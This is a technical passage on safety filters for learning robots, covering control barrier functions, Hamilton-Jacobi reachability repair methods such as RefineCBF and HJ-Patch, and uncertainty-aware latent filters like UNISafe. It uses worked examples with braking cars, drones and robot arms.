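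The same idea works for the car. Suppose its brakes deliver 5 m/s², its sensor readings have a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², and the engineer accepts a one-in-a-million chance that a bound is wrong. After a single reading of 5 m/s², the filter can rely on only 2.6 m/s² and must allow 19 m to stop from 10 m/s. Averaging 100 readings makes the uncertainty ten times smaller. If the average is also 5 m/s², the filter can rely on 4.8 m/s² and needs only 10.5 m to stop. The car can collect these readings without crashing, by braking on an empty road.

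Every new bound uses part of a total error budget ε. Feng and colleagues prove that the system stays safe for ever with probability at least 1 − ε, provided that the equations and the noise model are correct and the initial bounds hold. To keep the statistics valid, the program must set the readings' weights before it reads their values, and it can't reuse a reading in a later control cycle. Otherwise it could select the most favourable readings and overestimate the brakes' performance.

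The proof covers any task policy, including one that keeps changing, but it assumes that the unknown parameters stay constant. The bounds on those parameters can only tighten, so if the brakes wear out after the filter has arrived at 4.8 m/s², the filter will keep using that value. For a series of different environments, Feng and colleagues restart the inference at the start of each episode with a new error budget. A failure mid-episode would require the same reset, and something would first have to detect it.

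*LBA-CBF* (AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues, 2026) handles sudden changes by discarding old data. Its filter contains a large set of candidate models, for example with different winds and payloads. At each control step, the filter ranks the models by how well they predicted the last few movements and selects every model whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest. It then finds the action closest to the proposed one that meets the control barrier condition under all the selected models. In the main simulation, the ranking used only the last 0.1 seconds of data, so measurements from before a gust quickly stopped affecting it.

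In that simulation, a drone with 30% extra mass flew between obstacles while the wind reversed direction three times. It reached its goal safely from all 26 starting points. The best competing adaptive filter succeeded from 23, and a filter designed for the worst case stayed safe but never reached the goal. When a filter found no acceptable action, the program executed the unfiltered command. Every collision that occurred under a competing adaptive filter followed such a step, so a better fallback might have narrowed the gap. When a real drone flew past an obstacle in the wind from a fan, the new filter had no violations in eight flights, while the same filter with a fixed model had violations in six of eight.

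AL-Sunni and colleagues prove that the drone stays safe under three main conditions. The set of models must always contain one that is at least as pessimistic about the constraint as the true dynamics, the tolerance must be wide enough to keep that model, and some action must satisfy every condition the filter imposes. The filter can't check the first two while it runs, because the true dynamics are unknown. The researchers chose the tolerance by experiment, and on the real drone they used only the best-fitting model. The hardware results are therefore encouraging, but they don't demonstrate the guarantee.

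A failed joint can be harder to handle than a payload or a gust because it removes some of the movements a robot would use to recover. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) tested a sudden loss of power in a joint on a real 68 kg four-legged robot. The trained policy compensates for the fault without a separate filter, so fine-tuning it for a new reward would change the same weights that the robot relies on to cope.

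## Control barrier functions repaired while the robot runs

AL-Sunni and colleagues' drone filter updates its model of the wind within a tenth of a second but keeps the same barrier function. Their proof assumes that some action always meets the barrier condition. If the motors lose power or the wind is too strong for them to counter, there may be no such action, and the filter then needs a different barrier function as well as a better model. Computing one from scratch is usually too slow in flight, so several recent methods repair the old function instead.

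### The barrier condition and where the dynamics enter

A control barrier function h assigns each state a margin, which is positive inside the estimated safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. The filter lets the margin shrink, but more slowly the smaller it gets:

$$\dot h\ \ge\ -\gamma\,h$$

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and γ is a positive constant that sets how fast the robot may approach the edge. At the edge h is zero, so the margin cannot shrink and the robot cannot cross.

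Suppose a robot's command u is its speed towards a wall x metres away. With h = x and γ = 1 per second, the condition becomes u ≤ x, because the distance shrinks at rate u. If the task policy always proposes 1 m/s, the filter doesn't change the command until the robot is 1 m from the wall. It then allows at most 0.5 m/s at 0.5 m and 0.1 m/s at 0.1 m, so the robot keeps getting closer without touching the wall.

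For robots with several motors, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at every control step. Let the state change at the rate f(x) + g(x)u + w(x)d, where f is the motion without any command, g the effect of the command and w the effect of a disturbance d such as wind. The filter computes

$$\min_{u\in U}\ \lVert u-u_{\text{task}}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h\cdot(f+g\,u)+\min_{d\in D}\nabla h\cdot w\,d\ \ge\ -\gamma h$$

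U contains the commands the motors can carry out, and D contains the disturbances the filter allows for. The left side of the condition is ḣ under the worst disturbance in D. A typical robot can solve this problem more than 100 times a second with a standard solver.

The dynamics enter through f, g, w, U and D, and a change in any of them can invalidate the filter. If a 0.5 m/s wind pushes the robot towards the wall and the filter ignores it, the robot's real speed is x + 0.5, and it hits the wall at 0.5 m/s, 1.1 seconds after the filter first intervenes. A filter that allows for this wind enforces u ≤ x − 0.5, so it stops the robot from driving forward at 50 cm from the wall and makes it reverse if it gets any closer. But if the motors can reverse at only 0.3 m/s, no barrier function can prevent a collision, because a steady wind of 0.5 m/s eventually pushes the robot into the wall from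 any distance.

Weaker actuators have the same effect on the braking car. Its barrier is h = x − v²/(2a), the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance. With brakes that deliver the expected 5 m/s², full braking keeps h constant, so the car can always meet the condition. On the wet road the brakes deliver only 2.5 m/s², and at 10 m/s h shrinks by 5 m per second even under full braking. The car therefore can't meet the condition at the edge of the old safe set.

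A barrier function can also be wrong from the start because it leaves out part of the dynamics. *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (2026) compares two simulated robots among ten round obstacles, with 100 trials per setting. Even a naive hard constraint prevented every collision when commands set the robot's velocity directly, but when commands set its acceleration, the robot collided in 87% to 93% of trials under the naive constraint, depending on its top speed.

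A cautious value of γ makes a robot with limited motors slow, while an aggressive one can leave the optimisation without a solution or make the robot unsafe. Kim, Kee and Panagou (2025) explain this trade-off in *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, and adjust such parameters while the robot runs. If h itself is wrong, though, there may be no value of γ that works.

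### Computing the safe set as a game

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a method for computing a correct h. It treats safety as a game between the controller, which tries to keep the system away from failure, and a disturbance, which tries to cause it. Let ℓ(x) be the present distance to failure, negative if the constraint is already violated. The value of the game is the smallest distance that will ever occur if both sides play as well as they can:

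$$V(x)=\min_{\text{disturbance}}\ \max_{\text{control}}\ \min_{t\ge 0}\ \ell\big(x(t)\big)$$

The disturbance may react to the controller's moves but can't foresee them. The states with V ≥ 0 form the safe set.

A computer finds V by calculating over longer and longer time horizons. Suppose the car is moving at 10 m/s and is 12 m from the wall. With good braking on the dry road, its smallest distance from the wall is 12 m over a horizon of zero seconds, 4.5 m over one second and 2 m over two seconds. The value then stays at 2 m because the car has stopped. With the weaker braking on the wet road, the values are 12 m, 3.25 m and −3 m, and they settle at −8 m after four seconds. From this state, the car can stop before the wall on the dry road but not on the wet one.

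From any state in the safe set, some action keeps V from falling. A filter can therefore use V as its barrier with any positive γ and still find an acceptable action, if the model is right. Strictly speaking, the usual definition of a barrier function doesn't allow kinks where the slope is undefined, and V may have them.

The drawback is that the usual method stores V on a grid covering every combination of the state variables, and this grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 points per variable, the grid has 10,000 points for two variables (such as position and speed), 100 million for four and a trillion for six. This is why Oh and colleagues could not compute the safe set exactly for their simulated car.

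### Retreating when the model looks wrong

Engineers must choose the disturbance range D before computing V. As is usual with robust filters, a wider range protects against more disturbances but restricts the robot more. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) proposed learning the range from data and checking it continuously during operation.

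Their filter measures the difference between predicted and actual motion. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates a function and the uncertainty of that estimate, uses these measurements to estimate the disturbance in every state. The reachability computation then uses the 95% confidence interval as its range of disturbances. This range is narrow where the robot has collected data and wide where it has not, so the filter is stricter in states that a changing task policy has never visited.

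Recomputing V can take seconds or minutes. Between computations, the filter uses each new measurement to update λ, the probability that the disturbance in the current state lies within the range the filter assumed. Suppose the old data gave a disturbance estimate of 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², so the range runs from −0.98 to 0.98. If new measurements move the estimate to 0.8, λ falls from 95% to 64%. The task policy keeps control only while V is positive and λ is above a chosen threshold. Otherwise, the fallback takes over and steers towards higher V.

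A theorem proved by Fisac and colleagues gives the reason for intervening early. Each level of V bounds a region inside the safe set, and the regions shrink as V rises. If the assumed range is correct all along one boundary, the fallback can keep the robot inside it, even if the range is wrong elsewhere. A filter that waits until V reaches zero has only the outermost boundary left, while one that acts earlier may still be inside a boundary where the model holds.

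Checking a whole fence means computing a joint probability over many states, which was too slow for real-time use, so the experiments used λ for the current state only. This guarantees, with the stated probability, that the fallback won't reduce the margin at that moment, but not that the robot will stay safe forever.

Fisac and colleagues tested the system on small quadrotors learning to fly up and down between the floor and a 2.8 m ceiling. In the first flight, the task policy started in mid-air with all its weights at zero, so the drone fell. The filter commanded full thrust and stopped it just above the floor. After about 40 seconds the policy had learned to climb, and after 60 it roughly followed its target heights, without having crashed. The filter stayed fixed throughout while reinforcement learning changed the policy. The interventions slowed learning at first, because the algorithm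 learned little about its own commands while the filter was overriding them.

In the second flight, the filter estimated a new disturbance range from 10 seconds of data, then spent two more seconds computing an updated safe set, which was too large. The drone soon measured disturbances near the edge of the assumed range. The running check repeatedly made the drone climb away from the floor until a set based on 20 seconds of data replaced the faulty one.

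In the last experiment, a fan on the floor began to blow sideways at the drone after 45 seconds, a change the designers had not modelled. The drone used part of its thrust to hold its position, which disturbed its vertical motion, most strongly near the floor. Without the check, the drone hit the floor several times. With it, the filter detected the mismatch and kept the drone out of the windy region for the rest of the flight.

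The comparison shows one flight of each kind, and the filter did not recompute its safe set in either flight. The drone stayed safe by avoiding part of the room, so it could not have completed a task that required flying there. *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics* (2020) instead starts with a conservative safe set and updates it as the robot gathers information about its dynamics.

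### RefineCBF and HJ-Patch

Repairing a control barrier function can be much faster than computing a new one if the old one is nearly right. *Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Tonkens and Herbert, 2022) introduced RefineCBF, which starts the reachability computation from an approximate barrier. *Patching Approximately Safe Value Functions Leveraging Local Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Tonkens, Toofanian and colleagues, 2023) introduced HJ-Patch, which recomputes only the doubtful parts of the function. In both papers, the repair happens before deployment. *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) runs the two methods while the robot moves.

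The starting function can be a neural network, an engineer's formula, the barrier in use before the change, or just the distance to the nearest obstacle. RefineCBF first lowers it wherever it exceeds ℓ, then updates every grid point repeatedly:

$$h_{k+1}(x)=\min\Big\{\ell(x),\ h_k(x)+\Delta\,\max_{u\in U}\min_{d\in D}\nabla h_k\cdot F(x,u,d)\Big\}$$

F is the rate of change of the state, and Δ is a time step, 0.1 seconds in the experiments. If the margin would shrink even under the best action, the update lowers the value at that point. After k updates, the robot can avoid failure for at least kΔ seconds from any state with a non-negative value, as long as the surroundings and the dynamics stay the same. If the values stop changing, the states with h ≥ 0 are safe indefinitely.

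Values can also rise under this rule, which lets RefineCBF enlarge an overcautious safe set. But if the function isn't valid yet, the estimated set can temporarily grow to include more unsafe states. A variant called SafeAdapt-RefineCBF prevents this by allowing values only to fall until the estimated set is valid, then switching to the ordinary rule. A valid set stays valid under that rule, so the later growth adds only safe states.

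HJ-Patch only lowers the values of h, and it saves time by updating only points near the edge of the safe set. It starts with a list of the grid points where h is close to zero. After each update, it keeps the points whose values fell and adds their neighbours, because a lower value changes the slope of h at those neighbours. It removes points whose values didn't fall, along with any that are no longer near the edge. The repair is complete when the list is empty.

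| | RefineCBF | SafeAdapt-RefineCBF | HJ-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points updated | All | All | Doubtful points near the edge |
| Can the safe set grow? | Yes | Yes, after the first phase | No |
| Unsafe states that the filter counts as safe, during repair | May increase | Never increase | Never increase |
| Result if the repair converges | A valid safe set | A valid safe set | The largest valid safe set within the starting one |

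When the motors weaken or the disturbances grow, any point on the edge may no longer be safe, so HJ-Patch puts the whole edge back on its list. When an obstacle appears, HJ-Patch lowers h to the new ℓ wherever h exceeds it and adds only the affected points near the new edge. In both cases, SafeAdapt-RefineCBF returns to its first phase, while RefineCBF continues with the new values of U, D or ℓ.

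If the motors recover, the wind drops or an obstacle disappears, the old barrier function is still safe but stricter than necessary. RefineCBF can then enlarge the safe set again, but HJ-Patch can't, so it keeps enforcing the smaller set after a gust has passed.

### What the guarantees require

The safe set is guaranteed to be valid only once the computation has converged, and Tonkens and colleagues give no bound on how long that takes. The environment must not change in the meantime. Their methods therefore suit environments that change abruptly and then settle, rather than ones that change constantly, such as a varying wind.

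The repair also needs correct information about the change. A person or another system must supply the new motor limits, disturbance range or obstacle position, and the model F must be accurate apart from disturbances within that range. If the real wind exceeds the assumed maximum, the repair converges to a barrier computed for weaker wind. Fisac and colleagues' check can detect that a range is wrong, and RefineCBF can then compute a barrier for a new range.

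The guarantee that mistakes only decrease during repair applies to the map of safe states, not to the robot's position, which may already be in a region that has just become unsafe. For example, a drone may be flying through a gap when the wind starts. Tonkens and colleagues suggest sending the robot to the nearest state that still counts as safe, or tightening the barrier condition while the values are falling. The tighter condition may require more than the motors can deliver.

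### A simulated ground robot that discovers obstacles

Tonkens and colleagues compared the repair methods in a simulation of the Jackal, a small wheeled robot. Its four state variables are two position coordinates, speed and heading. The robot detected obstacles with a limited-range laser scanner as it drove towards its goal. It had to keep moving at 0.1 m/s or more, so it couldn't stop to avoid a collision.

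One baseline computed a barrier for each obstacle separately and enforced them all. Each barrier was correct on its own, but the robot might have to swerve left to avoid one obstacle and right to avoid the other. The combined filter therefore counted some states between the obstacles as safe when they weren't, and the robot collided. Another baseline recomputed the safe set from scratch after each discovery. This would have given the right answer, but it took too long, and the robot also collided.

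RefineCBF was fast enough on a graphics processor, but on an ordinary processor it was too slow and also failed. HJ-Patch kept the robot safe in 9 of 10 runs on the ordinary processor. The robot collided in the remaining run, and the logs showed that two successive updates had reached the filter late, which may explain the collision.

Nine successes in ten trials are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 55% to over 99%. The comparison is still useful because it separates two kinds of failure. The combined barriers were wrong, which a faster computer would not have fixed, whereas the recomputed safe set was correct but not ready in time.

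### A real drone in the wind

The hardware tests used RefineCBF and its two-phase variant, SafeAdapt-RefineCBF, which ran 2 to 5 updates a second on a powerful desktop computer. In the wind test, a small quadcopter had to fly through a narrow passage where a fan blew across its path. The filter had the wall positions, but its model initially included no wind. It started with a learned barrier that covered only a small region around the drone, and enlarged that region as the drone flew. When the drone entered the wind, SafeAdapt-RefineCBF shrank the safe set and then let it grow again.

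The drone got through in 9 of 10 trials. With the same filter but no information about the wind, it hit the wall in all 10. Tonkens and colleagues suspect that uneven airflow from the fan caused the adaptive version's one failure.

This is good evidence that a barrier can adapt to changed dynamics in flight, but the filter relied on a simulated wind sensor, disturbance ranges that the researchers had measured beforehand for different fan speeds, and motion-capture cameras that supplied the drone's position. The researchers also didn't compare it with a fixed filter that assumed the fan's wind everywhere from the start. Such a filter might also have let the drone through safely, or it might have kept the drone from entering the passage.

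In two other hardware tests, the surroundings changed instead of the dynamics. A drone avoided a hidden obstacle in all ten trials when the filter received updates about it, and hit the obstacle in all ten without them. Across five trials, a Jackal with updates always found another route after a block fell across its path, while the version without updates always drove into the block.

### Repair against an approaching hazard

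In the Jackal simulation, the filter corrected the robot's commands 50 times a second, but the barrier changed only 1 to 3 times a second. Most corrections therefore used an old barrier. At 1 m/s, the robot travelled 33 cm to 1 m between updates.

One update is seldom enough, since each extends the lookahead by only 0.1 seconds. Suppose the braking car used RefineCBF at three updates a second, and the road became wet when the car was 30 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s. The car now needs 20 m to stop, so it must start braking fully within one second. After that second, three updates have raised the barrier's stopping distance from 10 m to only 11.4 m. The filter still calculates a margin of 8.6 m and does not yet require full braking. Full correction takes 40 updates, or about 13 seconds, even if the filter receives the new braking rate immediately.

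Repair is quicker when the change is small or affects only a few states. After the real drone detected the hidden obstacle, RefineCBF converged again in less than two seconds, or at most ten updates. The drone was far enough from the obstacle for these updates to finish in time.

Repairing the barrier while the robot runs makes safety depend on the task policy again. Fine-tuning can't invalidate a converged barrier, but a policy fine-tuned for speed may approach obstacles faster and stay closer to the edge of the safe set, which leaves less time to repair the barrier after the dynamics change. Tonkens and colleagues did not test this, since their robots followed simple controllers that did not learn.

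A filter can gain time for repairs by first moving the robot to safety. In Fisac and colleagues' second flight, the running check kept the drone away from the floor while the program computed a better safe set. However, the robot needs somewhere safe to retreat to, and the car on the wet road has only one second before it must brake.

*Safety on the Fly* (2024) constructs a barrier during operation without using a grid. It simulates what a given policy would do under a range of disturbances. On hardware with model errors, the robot stayed safe with this barrier but collided when using a version that assumed perfect dynamics. In a driving simulation, allowing for disturbances reduced collisions only slightly, from 1.23 to 1.13 per lap, while the same planner without a barrier had 4.53. The result also depends on how well the chosen policy avoids danger, as with SAFTER's fixed stopping manoeuvre.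 In a simulation by Tonkens and colleagues, a drone whose filter relied on a fixed hovering manoeuvre stayed safe but got stuck behind an obstacle that it could fly over with RefineCBF.

Engineers can also do the slow computation in advance and store the results in a neural network. Tonkens, Shinde and colleagues (2025), in *From Space to Time*, point out that such filters usually assume detailed knowledge of every possible disturbance. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, trained networks that produce a new barrier from the robot's current observations as fast as the controller needs it. Each network predicts only how much to subtract from the distance to the nearest obstacle, and never a negative amount, so its errors can't make a position inside a detected obstacle count as safe. It can still underestimate how much room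 a fast robot needs to stop. One version handles systems with up to 13 state variables, whereas the repairs by Tonkens and colleagues have so far run in real time with no more than four.

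## Camera-based filters that treat unfamiliar situations as unsafe

The barrier repairs by Tonkens and colleagues start from a short list of numbers, such as a robot's position, speed and heading. Such a list is hard to write for a robot arm that pulls blocks out of a wobbling tower. The arm's filter has to learn from camera images what state the tower is in and how an action will change it. This kind of filter can approve a dangerous action because its training images never showed the result of that action.

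### Computing safety inside a learned model

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) introduced the latent safety filter, which has three learned parts. An encoder compresses camera images into a vector z, called the latent state. A world model predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. A classifier, trained on recordings with labelled failures, gives each latent state a margin ℓ(z), which is negative if the state is a failure.

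The safety value then comes from reachability, computed inside the world model:

$$V(z)=\min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\Big\}$$

Here z′ is the state the world model predicts after action a. V(z) is the smallest margin the robot will have if it acts as safely as possible from state z on, and the fallback policy always takes the action with the highest value. Both come from reinforcement learning on simulated experience, so the real robot never has to practise near a failure. While the robot runs, the filter predicts the state the proposed action would lead to and hands control to the fallback if that state's value is below a small threshold.

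Like FAITH's critic, V doesn't depend on the task policy, so fine-tuning the policy can't directly make V wrong. But a fine-tuned policy may take the robot into states that the recordings don't cover, where the world model's predictions can be badly wrong.

### An escape that exists only in the model

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) demonstrated the problem with a simulated car seen from above. The car had to avoid two regions, one of which it never entered in the recordings. When the world model simulated a drive into that region, the predicted images showed the car jumping out to a safe place.

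One such error is enough to mislead the filter, because V takes the maximum over all actions. Suppose the car is so close to a wall that turning left, turning right and going straight all end in a crash, with true values of −0.3, −0.3 and −0.4. The car hasn't hit anything yet, so the present margin is 0.2, but the true V is −0.3. If the model wrongly predicts that turning left leads into the open and gives it a value of 0.5, the computed V is 0.2 and the filter lets the car approach the wall. When the fallback takes over, it turns left, because that action has the highest predicted value.

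The jump also makes the error hard for simple detectors to catch. The car's predicted position after the jump appears in many recordings, so a check on the predicted state alone finds nothing unusual. The unusual part is the transition, which combines a state and an action that never appear together in the recordings.

### Measuring what the model does not know

UNISafe, a method by Seo and colleagues, adds an ensemble of small networks, ten for the car and five for the robot arms, that all learn to predict the next latent state from the same recordings. Each network starts from different random weights and outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution. The networks converge on similar predictions where the recordings are plentiful, but their predictions can differ more elsewhere.

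The networks may also predict a wide spread because the outcome is random, as when a block can fall either way. More data would not remove that randomness, so UNISafe separates it from ignorance:

$$u=H\Big(\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k\Big)-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(f_k)$$

Here f_k is the distribution predicted by network k, and H is an entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. The first part is the spread of all the predictions pooled together, and the second is the average spread of the individual predictions. Disagreement among the networks raises only the first part, while randomness raises both equally.

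Suppose two networks predict where a block will end up, each with a standard deviation of 1 cm. If their means are the same, u is 0. If the means are 4 cm apart, u is 0.68, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two networks. With the same 4 cm gap but standard deviations of 4 cm, u is only 0.12 because the two predictions overlap heavily.

The filter also needs a threshold ε above which a transition counts as unfamiliar. Seo and colleagues set it by conformal prediction, using recordings they had kept out of training. For the simulated arm, they used 100 such recordings. In each one, they found the value of u that only 5% of the steps exceeded, then sorted the 100 values and took the 96th smallest as ε. For a new recording from the same source, there is then at least a 95% chance that no more than 5% of the steps exceed ε.

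This guarantee limits false alarms in familiar situations. It doesn't limit how many unfamiliar transitions the filter misses, because the calibration recordings contain no such transitions. The filter's accuracy also depends heavily on ε. In a test with the car, the calibrated filter recognised 95% of unsafe states, but raising ε by 0.3 cut that to 43%. Lowering it by 0.3 increased the share of safe states rejected from 7% to 15%.

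### Turning unfamiliar states into states to avoid

A warning that the model is uncertain doesn't tell the robot what to do, and it may come too late. UNISafe therefore includes the uncertainty in the margin itself:

$$\tilde\ell=\min\big\{\ell(z),\ \kappa\,(\epsilon-u)\big\}$$

The constant κ is positive, so the new margin is negative if the state is a known failure or if the transition into it was unfamiliar. UNISafe then computes V with this margin. In the wall example, the imaginary escape to the left is an unfamiliar transition, so its value becomes negative, like those of the other two actions. The states that lead to the wall then get negative values too, and the filter intervenes while the car can still turn away.

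The fallback policy learns from the same values, so it also prefers familiar actions. If even the fallback's action has an uncertainty above ε, Seo and colleagues make the robot halt and wait for a person. In a test with a Jenga tower, the robot kept working when they changed the colour of the target block, but halted when the scene looked very different from the training images.

### Fewer failures, more interventions

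For the simulated car, Seo and colleagues could compare the filters with an exact safe set. They trained the filters on 1,000 careful drives and only 50 random ones, so the recordings contained few failures. Adding the uncertainty condition cut the share of unsafe states that the filter classed as safe from 30% to 5%. When the fallback controlled the car from all the safe starting points, the two versions did about equally well, with 98% and 97% of drives safe. From 181 difficult starts, with the car pointing at the obstacle, the uncertainty condition raised the share of safe drives from 63% to 82%. Its advantage in classifying states disappeared when the training data included 500 or more random drives, which suggests that the condition mainly compensates for missing data.

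In a harder simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The recordings came from a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Seo and colleagues tested the filters with that policy and with a second policy that had not produced any of the recordings and was trained to imitate 200 safe demonstrations. They also ran a version in which the blocks varied in size, weight and friction.

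| Task policy | Filter | Success | Failure | Time ran out | Steps with an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the recordings | None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| | Without uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| | UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Imitation | None | 52% | 44% | 4% | 0% |
| | Without uncertainty | 42% | 51% | 7% | 9% |
| | UNISafe | 57% | 15% | 28% | 38% |
| Imitation, varied blocks | None | 17% | 58% | 25% | 0% |
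| | Without uncertainty | 18% | 62% | 20% | 6% |
| | UNISafe | 38% | 31% | 31% | 22% |

The results with the imitation policy are the closest these experiments come to testing fine-tuning, because the filter had not trained with that policy. The filter that did not account for uncertainty led to more failures than using no filter. This was probably because the new policy proposed actions that the recordings did not cover, where the filter's values were too optimistic and its fallback had learned escapes that would not work in reality. UNISafe cut failures by about two thirds.

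But most of the failures it prevented with that policy became episodes that ran out of time. Failures fell by 29 percentage points, while successes rose by only 5. The filter overrode the policy in more than a third of all steps. Many of those interventions were probably unnecessary, though Seo and colleagues did not count the unnecessary ones separately. A version that didn't separate randomness from ignorance was even more restrictive. With the original policy, it intervened in 51% of steps, and 28% of its episodes ran out of time. Its failure rate was 18%, compared with 20% for UNISafe.

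Researchers replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had made a Jenga tower collapse, using a real robot arm. The tower fell in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and 82% with the filter without uncertainty, even though they gave that filter a stricter threshold to compensate for its inflated values. UNISafe intervened more than twice as often as the other filter. Because every sequence was dangerous, the test shows that UNISafe can stop bad actions but not how often it would block good ones. The blocks were also arranged in nearly the same way as in training.

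These figures suggest that if fine-tuning leads the policy to a new and better way of doing the task, a frozen filter of this kind will treat it as unsafe until someone retrains the model on examples of it. This error is safer than approving an action because the model wrongly predicts an escape, but it limits what the policy can learn.

### Changing the encoder makes the world model stale

A latent filter can also become wrong while the robot and its surroundings stay the same, because its inputs pass through an encoder. In *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied filters built on five encoders that other researchers had trained on large image collections, and on a sixth that they trained themselves together with a world model. In simulation, a humanoid robot had to put an apple in a bowl without its hand touching the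 bowl, a car had to avoid two obstacles, and a wheeled robot had to reach a goal in an area with hazards.

They trained each filter twice, once with the encoder frozen and once letting the safety training adjust it. They could not use the world model with the adjusted encoder, because it had learned to predict the frozen encoder's outputs and the adjusted encoder represented the same images by different numbers. Training a new world model took one to two days for each task and encoder, so they ran the adjusted filters without one, using a critic that scores the proposed action directly.

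The table compares frozen and fine-tuned encoders used with this critic, with results averaged over the six encoders. Violations are the number of time steps per episode spent in a forbidden state, and each filter ran for 50 episodes.

| Task | Violations: no filter | Violations: frozen | Violations: fine-tuned | Success: no filter | Success: frozen | Success: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
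| Humanoid and bowl | 5.0 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 36% | 22% | 34% |
| Car | 8.2 | 7.6 | 4.7 | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Wheeled robot | 61.1 | 56.1 | 31.6 | 100% | 44% | 22% |

Fine-tuning the encoder increased violations in only 2 of the 18 comparisons, both with the humanoid. For the wheeled robot, it made five of the six filters so cautious that the robot reached its goal less often. Fine-tuning the best encoder for the car cut violations from 5.0 to 0.6. A changing encoder is therefore not a problem in itself. In these filters, the critic learned alongside the encoder and stayed consistent with it, but the world model did not.

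If fine-tuning for reward changes an encoder that a filter shares with the task policy, the filter no longer meets the gradient condition for separation. In a latent filter, the world model, the classifier and the value function would then all be out of date. This is an inference, since Tabbara and colleagues adjusted their encoders only for safety. For example, fine-tuning might double an encoder output that gives the distance to a wall in metres, because larger numbers happen to help the policy. The policy's later layers could halve the number again, but a frozen braking filter would read 20 m when 10 m remain, as in the fog.

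Engineers can avoid this by freezing the shared encoder or giving the filter its own copy. A copy needs extra memory and computation, but the filters that Tabbara and colleagues measured each took at most 19.3 milliseconds per decision and used at most 611 megabytes, including the encoder and the world model.

In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) found that a separate encoder can also make the filter less restrictive. In their simulated maze, a planner pushed a ball towards a goal, and a block stood somewhere in the way. The block appeared in the camera images but not in the ball's position and speed readings. They compared a filter that used the planner's encoder, one whose encoder had learned from both the planner's objective and the safety labels, and one with a separate encoder trained only for safety. They set each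 filter's threshold so that the filter should accept about 2% of dangerous actions.

| Encoder | Safe actions refused | Dangers from the block accepted | Reachable goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's own | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| Trained for both purposes | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate | 16% | 3% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the goals, but 37% of all episodes ended with the ball hitting a wall and 11% with it hitting the block. The separate filter reduced these shares to 6% and 1%. The other two filters allowed even fewer wall contacts, partly because they often stopped the ball altogether.

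Mootz and colleagues traced the difference to the information each encoder keeps. They built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and dangerous in the other. The planner's encoder gave both scenes of a pair almost identical latent states, and its filter never distinguished them, since a filter cannot recover information that its encoder has dropped. The filter with the separate encoder judged both scenes correctly in 86% of the pairs. But the separate encoder was also a different type of network, so its training objective may not explain the whole gain. None of the encoders was fine-tuned for reward.

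### Dyna-SAuR: retraining the filter as the model improves

A frozen filter that avoids unfamiliar states confines the task policy to states the recordings cover. Dyna-SAuR, by Eisele and colleagues, learns the dynamics and the filter together and retrains the filter each time the policy has gathered new data. It works on measured states (four numbers for a cart with a pole, 17 for a two-legged walker), so it has no encoder that could change.

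Each round starts by training an ensemble of seven dynamics models on all the data so far. State-action pairs with low uncertainty form the certain set. A new filter then trains from scratch, entirely in runs simulated by the ensemble. It receives a reward of 1 for every step in which the system is both safe and within the certain set. If the system becomes unsafe or leaves the certain set, the filter receives a penalty of 100 and the run ends. A small penalty on restrictiveness stops the filter from blocking everything. In about half of the simulated runs, the filter corrects actions from the previous round's task policy with noise added. In the others it corrects random actions, so it learns to handle actions that the next task policy might propose.

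The filter divides the possible actions into allowed and forbidden parts with a flat boundary, then projects each proposed action onto the allowed part. For the cart, whose only action is a force between −1 and 1, the filter outputs a single number u. The sign of u gives the allowed direction, and its size determines how much the filter forbids, with the boundary at 2|u| − 1. If u = 0.6, the filter allows forces of 0.2 and above, so it changes a proposed force of −0.5 to 0.2. If u = 0.1, it allows forces of −0.8 and above. A filter that learned the boundary's direction and position as separate, unbounded numbers did not become reliable.

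Before the task policy continues, the program tests the filter in 2,000 new simulated runs for the cart or 1,000 for the walker. Training and testing alternate until the average length of these runs stops improving. The program then freezes the filter and trains a new task policy with the filter in place, using 40,000 steps in the real environment, which is also simulated here. The new data enlarge the certain set, and the next round begins.

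The test decides when to stop training but doesn't set a minimum level of safety, so a filter that stops improving while it is still poor would still be deployed. Because the test runs inside the learned model, it can't reveal the model's errors. Eisele and colleagues checked for these errors separately on the cart. In the first five rounds, every state-action pair they tested within the certain set had a one-step prediction error below 0.01.

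Eisele and colleagues ran ten random seeds for each task. The cart had to approach the end of its track without running off it or tipping the pole too far. No cart run had more than one failure, and Dyna-SAuR had the highest returns of the safe-learning methods tested. On the walker, its returns were about the same as PPO-Lagrangian's. A method with no safety mechanism had higher returns than Dyna-SAuR in both tasks. The walker's certain set grew less than the cart's, and its returns stopped improving, which Eisele and colleagues take as a sign that Dyna-SAuR explores high-dimensional systems poorly.

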